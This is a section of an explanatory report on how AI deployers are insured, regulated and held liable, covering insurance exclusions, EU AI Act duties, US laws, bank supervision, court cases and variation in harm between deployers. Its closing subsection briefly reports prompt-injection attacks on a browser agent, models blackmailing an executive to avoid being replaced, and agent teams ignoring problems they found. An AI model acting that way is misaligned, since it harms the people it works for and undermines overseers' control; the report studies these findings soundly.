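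Other exclusions go further. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged that one exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applied to 39 of the threats. That exclusion applies to policies that protect company directors and professionals, among others. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most clients haven't checked their cover.

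In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't mean it has done so. CSIS blames the retreat partly on insurers' inability to see which models their customers use, what they use them for, and whether the controls those customers describe exist. Contracts with AI vendors often limit what the vendor must pay, so a deployer without insurance may bear much of the loss itself.

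*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers still don't mention AI in their policies. This may lead to disputes when a customer makes a claim. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, Chubb argues that AI should count as a multiplier of risks it already insures, not as a separate risk. A chatbot leaking personal data, for example, is still a privacy incident. Chubb advises buyers to document who is responsible for AI before they renew their policies.

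### Who sells AI cover

A small group of specialists and a few large insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. The table gives examples, mostly from Leung and colleagues' catalog. The catalog is based largely on insurers' public descriptions, so a policy may cover less than its advertising suggests.

| Seller | Main cover | Start | Reported maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Guarantees that an AI product will perform as promised | 2018 | Not given |
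| Armilla | Liability for AI errors | April 2025 | $25 million |
| AIUC | Liability for agents, linked to AIUC-1 certification | July 2025 | $50 million |
| Coalition | AI incidents within a cyber policy | 2025 | Not given |
| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized companies | January 2026 | Not given |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | March 2026 | Not given |
| Cowbell | A company's own losses and claims against it from AI agents | January 2027 | Not given |

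CSIS says specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues say the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much. Insurers also include AI cover in broader policies. CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026. Cowbell's cyber policy for companies with revenues between $250 million and $1 billion explicitly covers AI, with limits of up to $10 million.

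Cowbell's separate AI policy, for small and medium-sized US businesses, comes close to using a deployer score. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that underwriters consider three "Cowbell Factors" alongside other information. The factors cover how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority those tools have and what controls govern them. Businesses that use Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT can connect to Cowbell's systems to access the factors. This connection may be an early version of the data sharing that Trout and colleagues want.

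Cowbell's AI liability insurance applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or gives inaccurate answers, among other failures. It can cover customers' claims and money the business cannot recover, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent misreads approval records and pays for canceled orders without anyone signing off. A supplier then goes out of business, and some of the money cannot be recovered. An underwriter who had asked whether the payment system enforced approvals might have noticed the weakness.

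Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million and plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions in advance and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Through this monitoring, Harbor could observe whether a customer's controls work instead of relying on a form. It would also have a financial reason to block too much, because it would pay for the mistakes it let through, while the customer would bear most of the cost of the useful work it stopped.

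### Discounts for better controls

At the end of 2026, no AI insurer appears to have published a scale of discounts for better controls. Bacudo mentions no price reduction for a business that scores well on the Cowbell Factors. The discounts of 25% and 40% that Trout and colleagues cite come from cyber and nuclear insurance. Insurers may offer discounts privately. Cowbell sells its AI policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators don't approve its prices in advance. Outsiders therefore have little chance of finding out how much a good score lowers the price.

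Controls seem to have a more visible effect on whether a company can get cover. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of coverage. But insurers may still overlook important weaknesses. Leung and colleagues found no product that appeared to directly price the risk of combining private data, untrusted material and external communication, a combination that breaks the rule of two. They recommend that underwriters consider it when choosing customers and setting conditions.

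The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce risk. Trout (2026), who finished the underlying research before joining AIUC, responds to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He accepts that insurers lose an important tool if they price only by a company's size, its industry and how widely it uses AI. But he argues that even these crude premiums could discourage excessive use, because companies that use AI more would pay more. If the retailer's premium depended only on those factors, though, hiring better reviewers wouldn't lower it.

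## What the law requires of deployers

A business that doesn't want an insurer examining its controls can go without AI insurance, but it can't opt out of the law. The EU and several American states and cities impose duties on deployers that are separate from the rules on large developers. Most require deployers to keep records, name responsible staff or inform the people affected. A few also require them to do the work well, but none produces a score.

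### Providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others perform tasks listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits and judging whether a person can repay a loan. The law firm's contract reader and the retailer's refund agent would probably not be high-risk.

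Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definitions as amended in July 2026. Providers include companies that market an AI system and companies that put one into service under their own name only for their own use. A company can therefore be both the provider and the deployer of a tool it never sells. People who use AI only for personal purposes are not deployers.

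The provider has more to do. Before launch it must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as training data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A deployer can take on these duties by what it does to a system it has bought. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
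- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Whether replacing the underlying model counts might therefore depend on what the provider had planned for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, points out that AI systems change frequently. In June 2026 the Commission was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification.

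When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider must help it. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. An original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### A bank that builds a loan-scoring tool

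Suppose a bank pays for access to a language model and builds a tool on it. The tool reads an applicant's income and payment history and produces a score, which loan officers use when deciding on mortgages.

The bank first has to work out whether the tool is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give a mortgage-scoring tool as an example. The draft, which isn't binding, excludes tools whose main purpose is detecting fraud, tools used solely for travel loans or premium credit cards, and tools that score companies instead of people. A tool that only sets the interest rate would not be high-risk either, even if it relied on a credit score from elsewhere, but a tool that both established the score and set the rate would be.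 The same bank, with the same staff and the same model, could therefore have extensive duties for one product and almost none for another. This brings the Act closest to the third position, which judges each system in its setting.

The bank must then determine its role, which depends on what it bought and what it did with it.

| What the bank does | Its role for this tool |
|---|---|
| Buys a finished credit-scoring product and follows the instructions | Deployer |
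| Puts its own brand on that product | Deployer and provider, though a contract may divide the duties differently |
| Modifies the product substantially | Deployer and provider |
| Uses a general-purpose assistant that isn't high-risk to score applicants | Deployer and provider |
| Builds its own tool on a bought model | Deployer and provider |

The bank in the example is in the last row. It needs a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and other help it will get. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this rule unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a bank that had simply downloaded an open-source general-purpose model would get the developer to sign an agreement.

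The supplier's advertising matters for the bank in the fourth row. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) consider an assistant that its supplier markets as useful for nearly everything. The assistant's purpose would include high-risk uses, especially if they were feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service would not exclude them if the sales material suggested otherwise. The supplier would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank might be only a deployer.

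As a provider, the bank must demonstrate that the tool meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For credit scoring, the Act lets providers do this themselves. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, the result would be a declaration rather than a certificate.

As a deployer, the bank must also assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 27*, this duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score people's credit or to price their life or health insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI doesn't owe this assessment, although its system is high-risk too. The bank has to describe:

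- how it will use the tool, how often and for how long
- which groups of people the tool could affect, and what harm it could do them
- how staff will oversee it
- what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The bank sends the results to the national authority on a standard questionnaire. The authority doesn't have to approve them before the bank starts using the tool. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an assessment that it or the provider has already done.

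Once the tool is running, *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets the bank's duties. The bank must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. Because the bank is also the provider here, informing the provider might mean one department notifying another.

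A bank already subject to EU rules on internal governance can satisfy the basic duty to monitor its AI systems by following those rules. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the quality of the monitoring then depends on banking law and on how closely bank supervisors look at AI.

### The postponed dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone both dates. The delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support were in place (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). CERRE recounts that the Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The amendment entered into force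 on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, including the bank's tool, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before a cut-off date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that launched a simple scoring tool early could therefore avoid the high-risk rules for years if it left the tool alone, but would be more likely to come under them if it kept improving the tool.

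### Which duties measure performance

The table takes the main deployer duties and asks what an inspector could learn from the evidence a company would probably keep.

| Duty | Likely evidence | What the evidence may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Job descriptions, training records | How many wrong scores they catch |
| Use suitable input data | Checks on the data | Whether the resulting decisions are right |
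| Monitor the system and stop using it if it presents a risk | Alerts, reports to the provider | Problems that nobody noticed |
| Keep logs | The logs | Whether anyone reads them |
| Inform the people affected | Copies of the notices | Whether anyone can get a mistake corrected |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | A completed questionnaire | Whether the promised measures work |

The first three duties contain a standard of quality, while the last three are mostly paperwork as far as the deployer's own skill is concerned. Terren's criticism that a company could comply while giving its reviewers thirty seconds per decision is therefore a little too strong. Article 26 requires reviewers to have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and a regulator could argue that thirty seconds isn't adequate support for judging a mortgage application.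 That argument won't be tested until the duties apply and somebody brings a case.

The Act sets a standard, but it doesn't require deployers to calculate how many errors their staff catch. Suppose two banks each process 10,000 applications a year, and each bank's tool gets 500 wrong. Loan officers correct 450 of the errors at one bank and 50 at the other. Both banks could have identical job descriptions, training certificates and impact assessments.

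If the logs recorded the tool's score and the officer's final decision, an inspector could count how often staff overruled the tool, then recheck a sample of cases to see whether they overruled the right ones. This would take more work than reading a policy, but it would measure the difference between Firm A and Firm B. The Act would make some of the data for a deployer score available, but it wouldn't require anyone to produce the score.

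### Colorado, California and New York City

In 2024, Colorado passed what its supporters called the country's first comprehensive AI law. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact, which made it the American law most like a deployer assessment. It never took effect because the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, before the June 30 start date.

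Colorado's new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops many of the earlier act's procedural duties, including impact assessments. The remaining duties mainly concern transparency. A business has disclosure duties when the technology affects an "adverse outcome". Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains that this means a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them materially worse terms. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to prepare for duties concerning notices, records and reviews.

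In early December 2026 the law was not yet in force. It is due to start on January 1, 2027, but the law firm Skadden notes that this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the required rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Skadden and another law firm, Goodwin, connect the rewrite of the law with pressure from the Trump administration, which has set out to challenge state AI laws.

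Notices can reveal poor performance if people act on them. If many rejected applicants asked for a review and the business reversed half of those decisions, that would be a bad sign. But a business can disclose everything the law requires and still make bad decisions, and if the people affected don't complain, there is no record of the mistake.

Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in effect since October 1, 2025, apply the state's existing ban on employment discrimination to automated systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The regulations don't require anyone to test a hiring tool for bias, but if an applicant sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested it, how good and recent the testing was, and how the employer responded to the results. The regulations come closer to judging performance than most of the AI Act's deployer duties do, though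 only after someone has complained.

A second set of California rules, from the state's privacy agency, requires businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions to comply by January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They don't apply if a person makes the decision, provided that person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

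New York City's Local Law 144 is the best studied of the American rules, because the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit consists mostly of one calculation:

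Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Auditors report such ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued under ordinary discrimination law might use the figure as evidence. Some employers can rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, and the published ratio may then be a poor guide to how the tool works at any one of them.

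Compliance appears to be poor. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. The investigators couldn't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website used no such tool or had decided that its tool didn't count.

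New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A scoring system for deployers would probably also miss noncompliance if it let companies decide whether they needed a score and had few inspectors to check.

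### Banks and the models they buy

Bank supervisors were asking how banks used models long before lawmakers took an interest in AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Under it, a bank was responsible for every model it relied on, including those it bought. A bank that couldn't see inside a vendor's credit model was still expected to test whether the model worked on the bank's own customers. Although SR 11-7 was not a regulation, banks generally treated it as mandatory.

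On April 17, 2026, the agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the central idea. Banks should still validate vendors' products, find out how the products were designed and how they perform, and compare their output with actual outcomes. The same principles apply if the vendor won't reveal the code or data.

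In the new guidance, the agencies also recognize that similar models may present different risks at different banks. Even a sound and accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it. The agencies divide the risk much as in the earlier arithmetic for Firms A and B. A model has an inherent risk, which depends on factors such as its complexity and the quality of its data. The bank adds exposure, which is how much business depends on the model, and purpose, which is how important the model's task is.

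The agencies include "effective challenge" in sound practice, meaning that experts examine a model critically and get it changed if necessary. Those experts need enough skill and independence, and enough standing in the bank to be heard. An assessor could apply these three criteria to any deployer's reviewers. A junior associate at a law firm, for example, might be able to spot a faulty AI summary but lack the standing to make a partner stop using the tool.

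However, the revision weakens the guidance. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The second change, which matters more for AI, is that the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. They expect a bank's general risk management to cover it. If the bank in the earlier example were American, the guidance would apply to its loan-scoring tool if the tool used a conventional statistical model but not if it used a language model, even though the language model would probably be harder to validate. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring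 models and announces that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Bank supervision is therefore a weaker precedent for deployer duties than when advocates began citing it. It still shows that supervisors can examine a buyer's use of a model without access to the model's internals.

### Supervisors who grade a firm's use of AI

US bank examiners already give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5, based partly on how well its management controls risk. Poor control of an AI system could lower the rating, but the bank's capital and loans would also affect it, and outsiders would not learn how much the AI had contributed.

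Insurance regulators have come closer to assessing AI use separately. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. By late 2025 about half the states had issued a version of it. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written program for governing AI, with named responsibilities, testing and checks on suppliers. An insurer that buys a claims-handling model from a vendor is still responsible for any unfair decisions it makes with that model.

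The association then drafted an evaluation tool to help examiners check this, and a dozen states planned to try it in 2026. Its four parts cover how much AI the insurer uses and for what, its governance, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data those systems use. An examiner could begin with the first part and go further only where the answers suggested a problem, which would address the shortage of expert staff that makes large-scale assessment difficult.

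This is the closest thing to an official deployer score in the United States, but it was designed to guide an examination, not to produce a public grade. Insurers also describe their own controls, so the value of their answers depends on how often examiners check them against logs and decisions. These insurers may soon ask customers similar questions before selling them AI coverage.

### Who pays after a failure

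Courts also assess deployers, in a sense, when they decide who must compensate someone harmed by an AI system. If the deployer always has to pay, it has a reason to improve its controls even if no regulator inspects them.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's site said they couldn't, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers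 had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The amount was tiny and the decision doesn't bind other courts. The reasoning is still useful to anyone assessing deployers, because it depended on whether the airline had taken enough care rather than on the quality of the underlying model. Nobody sued the company that built the chatbot, so the case doesn't settle whether a vendor could also be liable.

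That question is at the center of *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, who applied for many jobs through employers that used Workday's software, alleges that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He sued Workday, not the employers. In 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday might have been the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). No court has ruled that Workday discriminated.

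The latest dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argued that the three features at issue came from two different companies and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organizations use its software.

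This is a defendant's argument, but it resembles the case for scoring deployers. If customers configure the features very differently, the same software could treat applicants fairly at one employer and unfairly at another, and a test of the software alone would miss the difference. The applicants need to show that they have enough in common to sue together, which is easier if the software works much the same way everywhere. The judge's decision could therefore depend partly on how much deployers of one product differ.

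The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts some responsibility from deployers to their suppliers. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and requires its manufacturer to compensate people harmed by a defect, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A company that supplied a defective component, such as a model, can also be liable. So can a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, much as a deployer can become a provider under the AI Act.

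The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can blame the deployer. If a defective diagnostic system and a hospital's mistake together injure a patient, the hospital's fault doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer's insurer would then have reason to care which hospitals bought the system and how well they ran it.

But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that wasn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so Moffatt could not have used it to recover the fare, and neither could someone whom the bank's tool wrongly refused a mortgage. They would have to rely on contract, consumer or discrimination law, and in most cases their claim would be against the deployer.

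## How much harm varies between deployers of the same model

A deployer may have to pay for harm its AI causes even if it is no riskier than other businesses that use the same model. If those businesses all had similar losses on the same work, an insurer could set prices from the model and the task, and a deployer score would add little. Insurers normally look for differences between businesses in loss records, but AI loss records are sparse, and two reports from 2026 seem to contradict each other about whether deployers appear in them.

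### Two reports that seem to disagree

In March 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published a report with MIT and Testudo, which sells AI liability cover to deployers. Hill and Pocock, in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, argue that courts and regulators increasingly hold deployers, rather than vendors, accountable for AI failures. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), the report concludes that businesses using AI tools they bought carry most of the risk. It counts more than 700 US lawsuits about generative AI between 2020 and 2025, with filings growing 137% in the last year.

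In October, Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, covered a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers "barely register". Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports the same two counts from *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson wrote for the research organization RAND.

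The reports answer different questions. Hill and Pocock base their conclusion about deployers on law and contracts, which determine who pays for a loss regardless of how likely one is. Vendors typically cap their liability at 12 months of fees and don't warrant that the product will perform. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* gives the example of a business that pays $100,000 a year and so can recover at most $100,000. If a faulty answer cost that business $2 million, it would bear at least 95% of the loss.

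Of the 249 lawsuits Romanosky and Robinson examined, 150 (60%) alleged that developers had infringed intellectual property or trained their models improperly. A law firm that only bought a tool for reading contracts would have had no part in either. Of the 713 incidents they examined, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, where the person using the model is often a fraudster or a propagandist. Malicious actors also caused the overwhelming majority of AI incidents with direct losses above $1 million, according to an MIT tracker cited by Gallagher, the broker that owns Gallagher Re. RAND cautions that many entries in such databases are not fully confirmed.

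The two sets of lawsuits also differ in size and content. Patent and copyright claims make up 23% of Gallagher Re's total, or about 160 cases, while RAND has 150 in a slightly different category. Most of the difference between the totals therefore comes from other kinds of lawsuit, of which Gallagher Re has about 540 and RAND has 99. Many of those extra cases could involve deployers, but they could equally be claims against chatbot makers or against companies that exaggerated their AI to investors.

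Counts that use still other rules appear in Carolino's *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* (2026), AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026*, and *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) by Armilla, which sells AI insurance.

| Count | Cases | What it covers | Who or what the cases concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher Re, in Risk & Insurance | Over 700 | US generative AI lawsuits, 2020–2025 | 11.9% patents, 11.2% copyright, 10.2% personal injury, including privacy |
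| J.S. Held, a consultancy, in Carolino | 468 | AI disputes to September 2026 | Copyright and training data prominent; newer cases turn to how systems behave in use |
| RAND, in Hinton | 249 | Generative AI lawsuits | 60% intellectual property or training by developers |
| Armilla | 189 | US cases and enforcement actions since 2012 | Over half of those analyzed allege poor validation or deceptive claims about performance |
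| AI Law Wiki | 168 | Federal district court cases to early 2026 | OpenAI a defendant in 71 |

*AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) reports that the first lawsuits targeted developers and that the current wave increasingly centers on deployers, though copyright is still the largest category by number and by money. Anthropic, a developer, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). That equals 30,000 deployer claims of $50,000 each.

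The reports are compatible, because deployers can be legally exposed and still make up few of the defendants. Neither report compares deployers of the same model.

### Losses filed under other names

Deployers' losses from AI are also harder to identify. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in Allianz's claims data. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, explains that insurers file many AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability. If employees used a public chatbot without telling anyone, the business itself may not know that AI played a part.

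A fifth of the insurance professionals who answered Gallagher's 2026 survey said their customers had suffered AI-related losses or made claims for them. Underwriters of lawyers' malpractice insurance also report rising losses as the profession adopts AI (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). These are opinions from people whose industry sells insurance, but they agree with court findings. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) found that cases where courts caught lawyers or self-represented litigants misusing generative AI increased sevenfold in 2025. Invented citations are unusually easy to catch because the other side looks them up, while a faulty contract summary may go unchecked until the contract is disputed years later.

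When people do sue, they may sue the vendor, as Mobley did with Workday. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, described in WilmerHale's *Year in Review* (2026), a federal court allowed a privacy claim to proceed against the company whose AI assistant handles restaurants' phone calls. One such lawsuit can cover the customers of many restaurants, and the record then doesn't show whether some restaurants used the assistant more carefully than others.

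Comparing deployers would require knowing which model each one used and how much, and the public record rarely includes either. TechRound reports that most of the 2025 entries in the AI Incident Database name no specific tool. ChatGPT was named in 35 and Claude in 11, but these counts don't show which is safer, because ChatGPT has far more users.

An insurer with complete claims data could test whether deployers of the same model differ in risk. Suppose 1,000 law firms of similar size use the same contract reader and make 20 claims in a year. If every firm had the same risk, the chance of a given firm making two or more claims would be about 1 in 5,000, so the insurer should expect to see no such firm in most years. Five such firms would be strong evidence that risk differed between firms. The cause might be their staff, their settings or the kind of contracts they read, and the insurer would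 have to investigate further to find out which.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Hospitals are a better comparison because many buy the same predictive model and record what happened to each patient. Epic, whose software manages patient records at many American hospitals, supplies a model that alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a conventional statistical model and doesn't generate text.

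*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own figures and 0.5 for guessing. At the setting the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Some of the gap between the study's score and Epic's may be due to differences in how they identified sepsis cases.

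*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons et al., 2023) compared nine hospitals in a single network that used the same model. The model's accuracy varied among them, and the variation was related to how common sepsis was and how ill the patients already were, including how many had cancer. The differences came mostly from the patients, not from how well anyone ran the hospitals. A score for the whole network would also have given all nine the same grade. The finding supports judging each AI system where it runs more than it supports scoring deployers.

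How staff respond to a warning is closer to what a deployer score would measure. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to have the Epic model's alerts either shown to doctors and pharmacists or hidden. Patients whose alerts were shown typically got antibiotics 2.3 hours after arriving, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A model that had looked poor in Michigan helped in a department that had worked out who should see its warnings and what they should do next. But the trial measured the effect of showing alerts at only one organization, so we can't tell from it how many other hospitals handle them badly.

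Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different sepsis model at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged before treatment, the adjusted in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for the rest. The study did not assign patients to a fast or slow response, and clinicians may have been slower with patients whose symptoms were confusing and who might have done worse anyway. Even so, if faster responses account for part of the difference, two hospitals with the same model could have quite different death rates because staff at one have learned to ignore the alerts.

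Hospitals differ in whether they test the models they use. Nong and colleagues, in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have run these tests. This is direct evidence that organizations differ in their practices, but not that they differ in harm, because the survey didn't cover whether patients fared better at hospitals that tested.

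By testing the model, a hospital could at least have learned whether its results looked like Epic's or like Michigan's. In 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it, the health news site STAT reported. That moves some of the responsibility to the hospital, which needs enough patients and statisticians to do the training properly. It also means that two hospitals using "the Epic sepsis model" may now have different models.

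### The same model with different settings

Experiments on language models can hold the model fixed more strictly, because researchers run the same model repeatedly and change only its instructions, tools or permissions.

*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Anthropic, 2025) reports tests of an AI agent that controls a web browser. Testers tried 123 cases based on 29 kinds of attack, with hostile instructions hidden in places such as emails and web pages. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. A business that left such protections off would run about twice the risk from these attacks as one that used the same model with them on.

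Written instructions appear to be a weaker protection. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of email at fictional companies, and some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less frequent but far from eliminated it. This supports the low marks Leung and colleagues give to limits that exist only as instructions.

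Bad instructions can also do harm in real use. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed a software update that had restored old instructions for about 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not at fault. xAI had an interest in defending its model, and a better-trained model might have ignored the instructions, but Grok's behavior did change when its instructions changed. xAI was both the developer and the deployer, so a deployer assessment would have been an inspection of xAI.

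The most suggestive experiment for a deployer score is in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026), which investigated why several agents working together can act less safely than one agent alone. On software and consulting tasks, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less, and they more often ignored problems they found or passed them on. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticize each other's work didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification.

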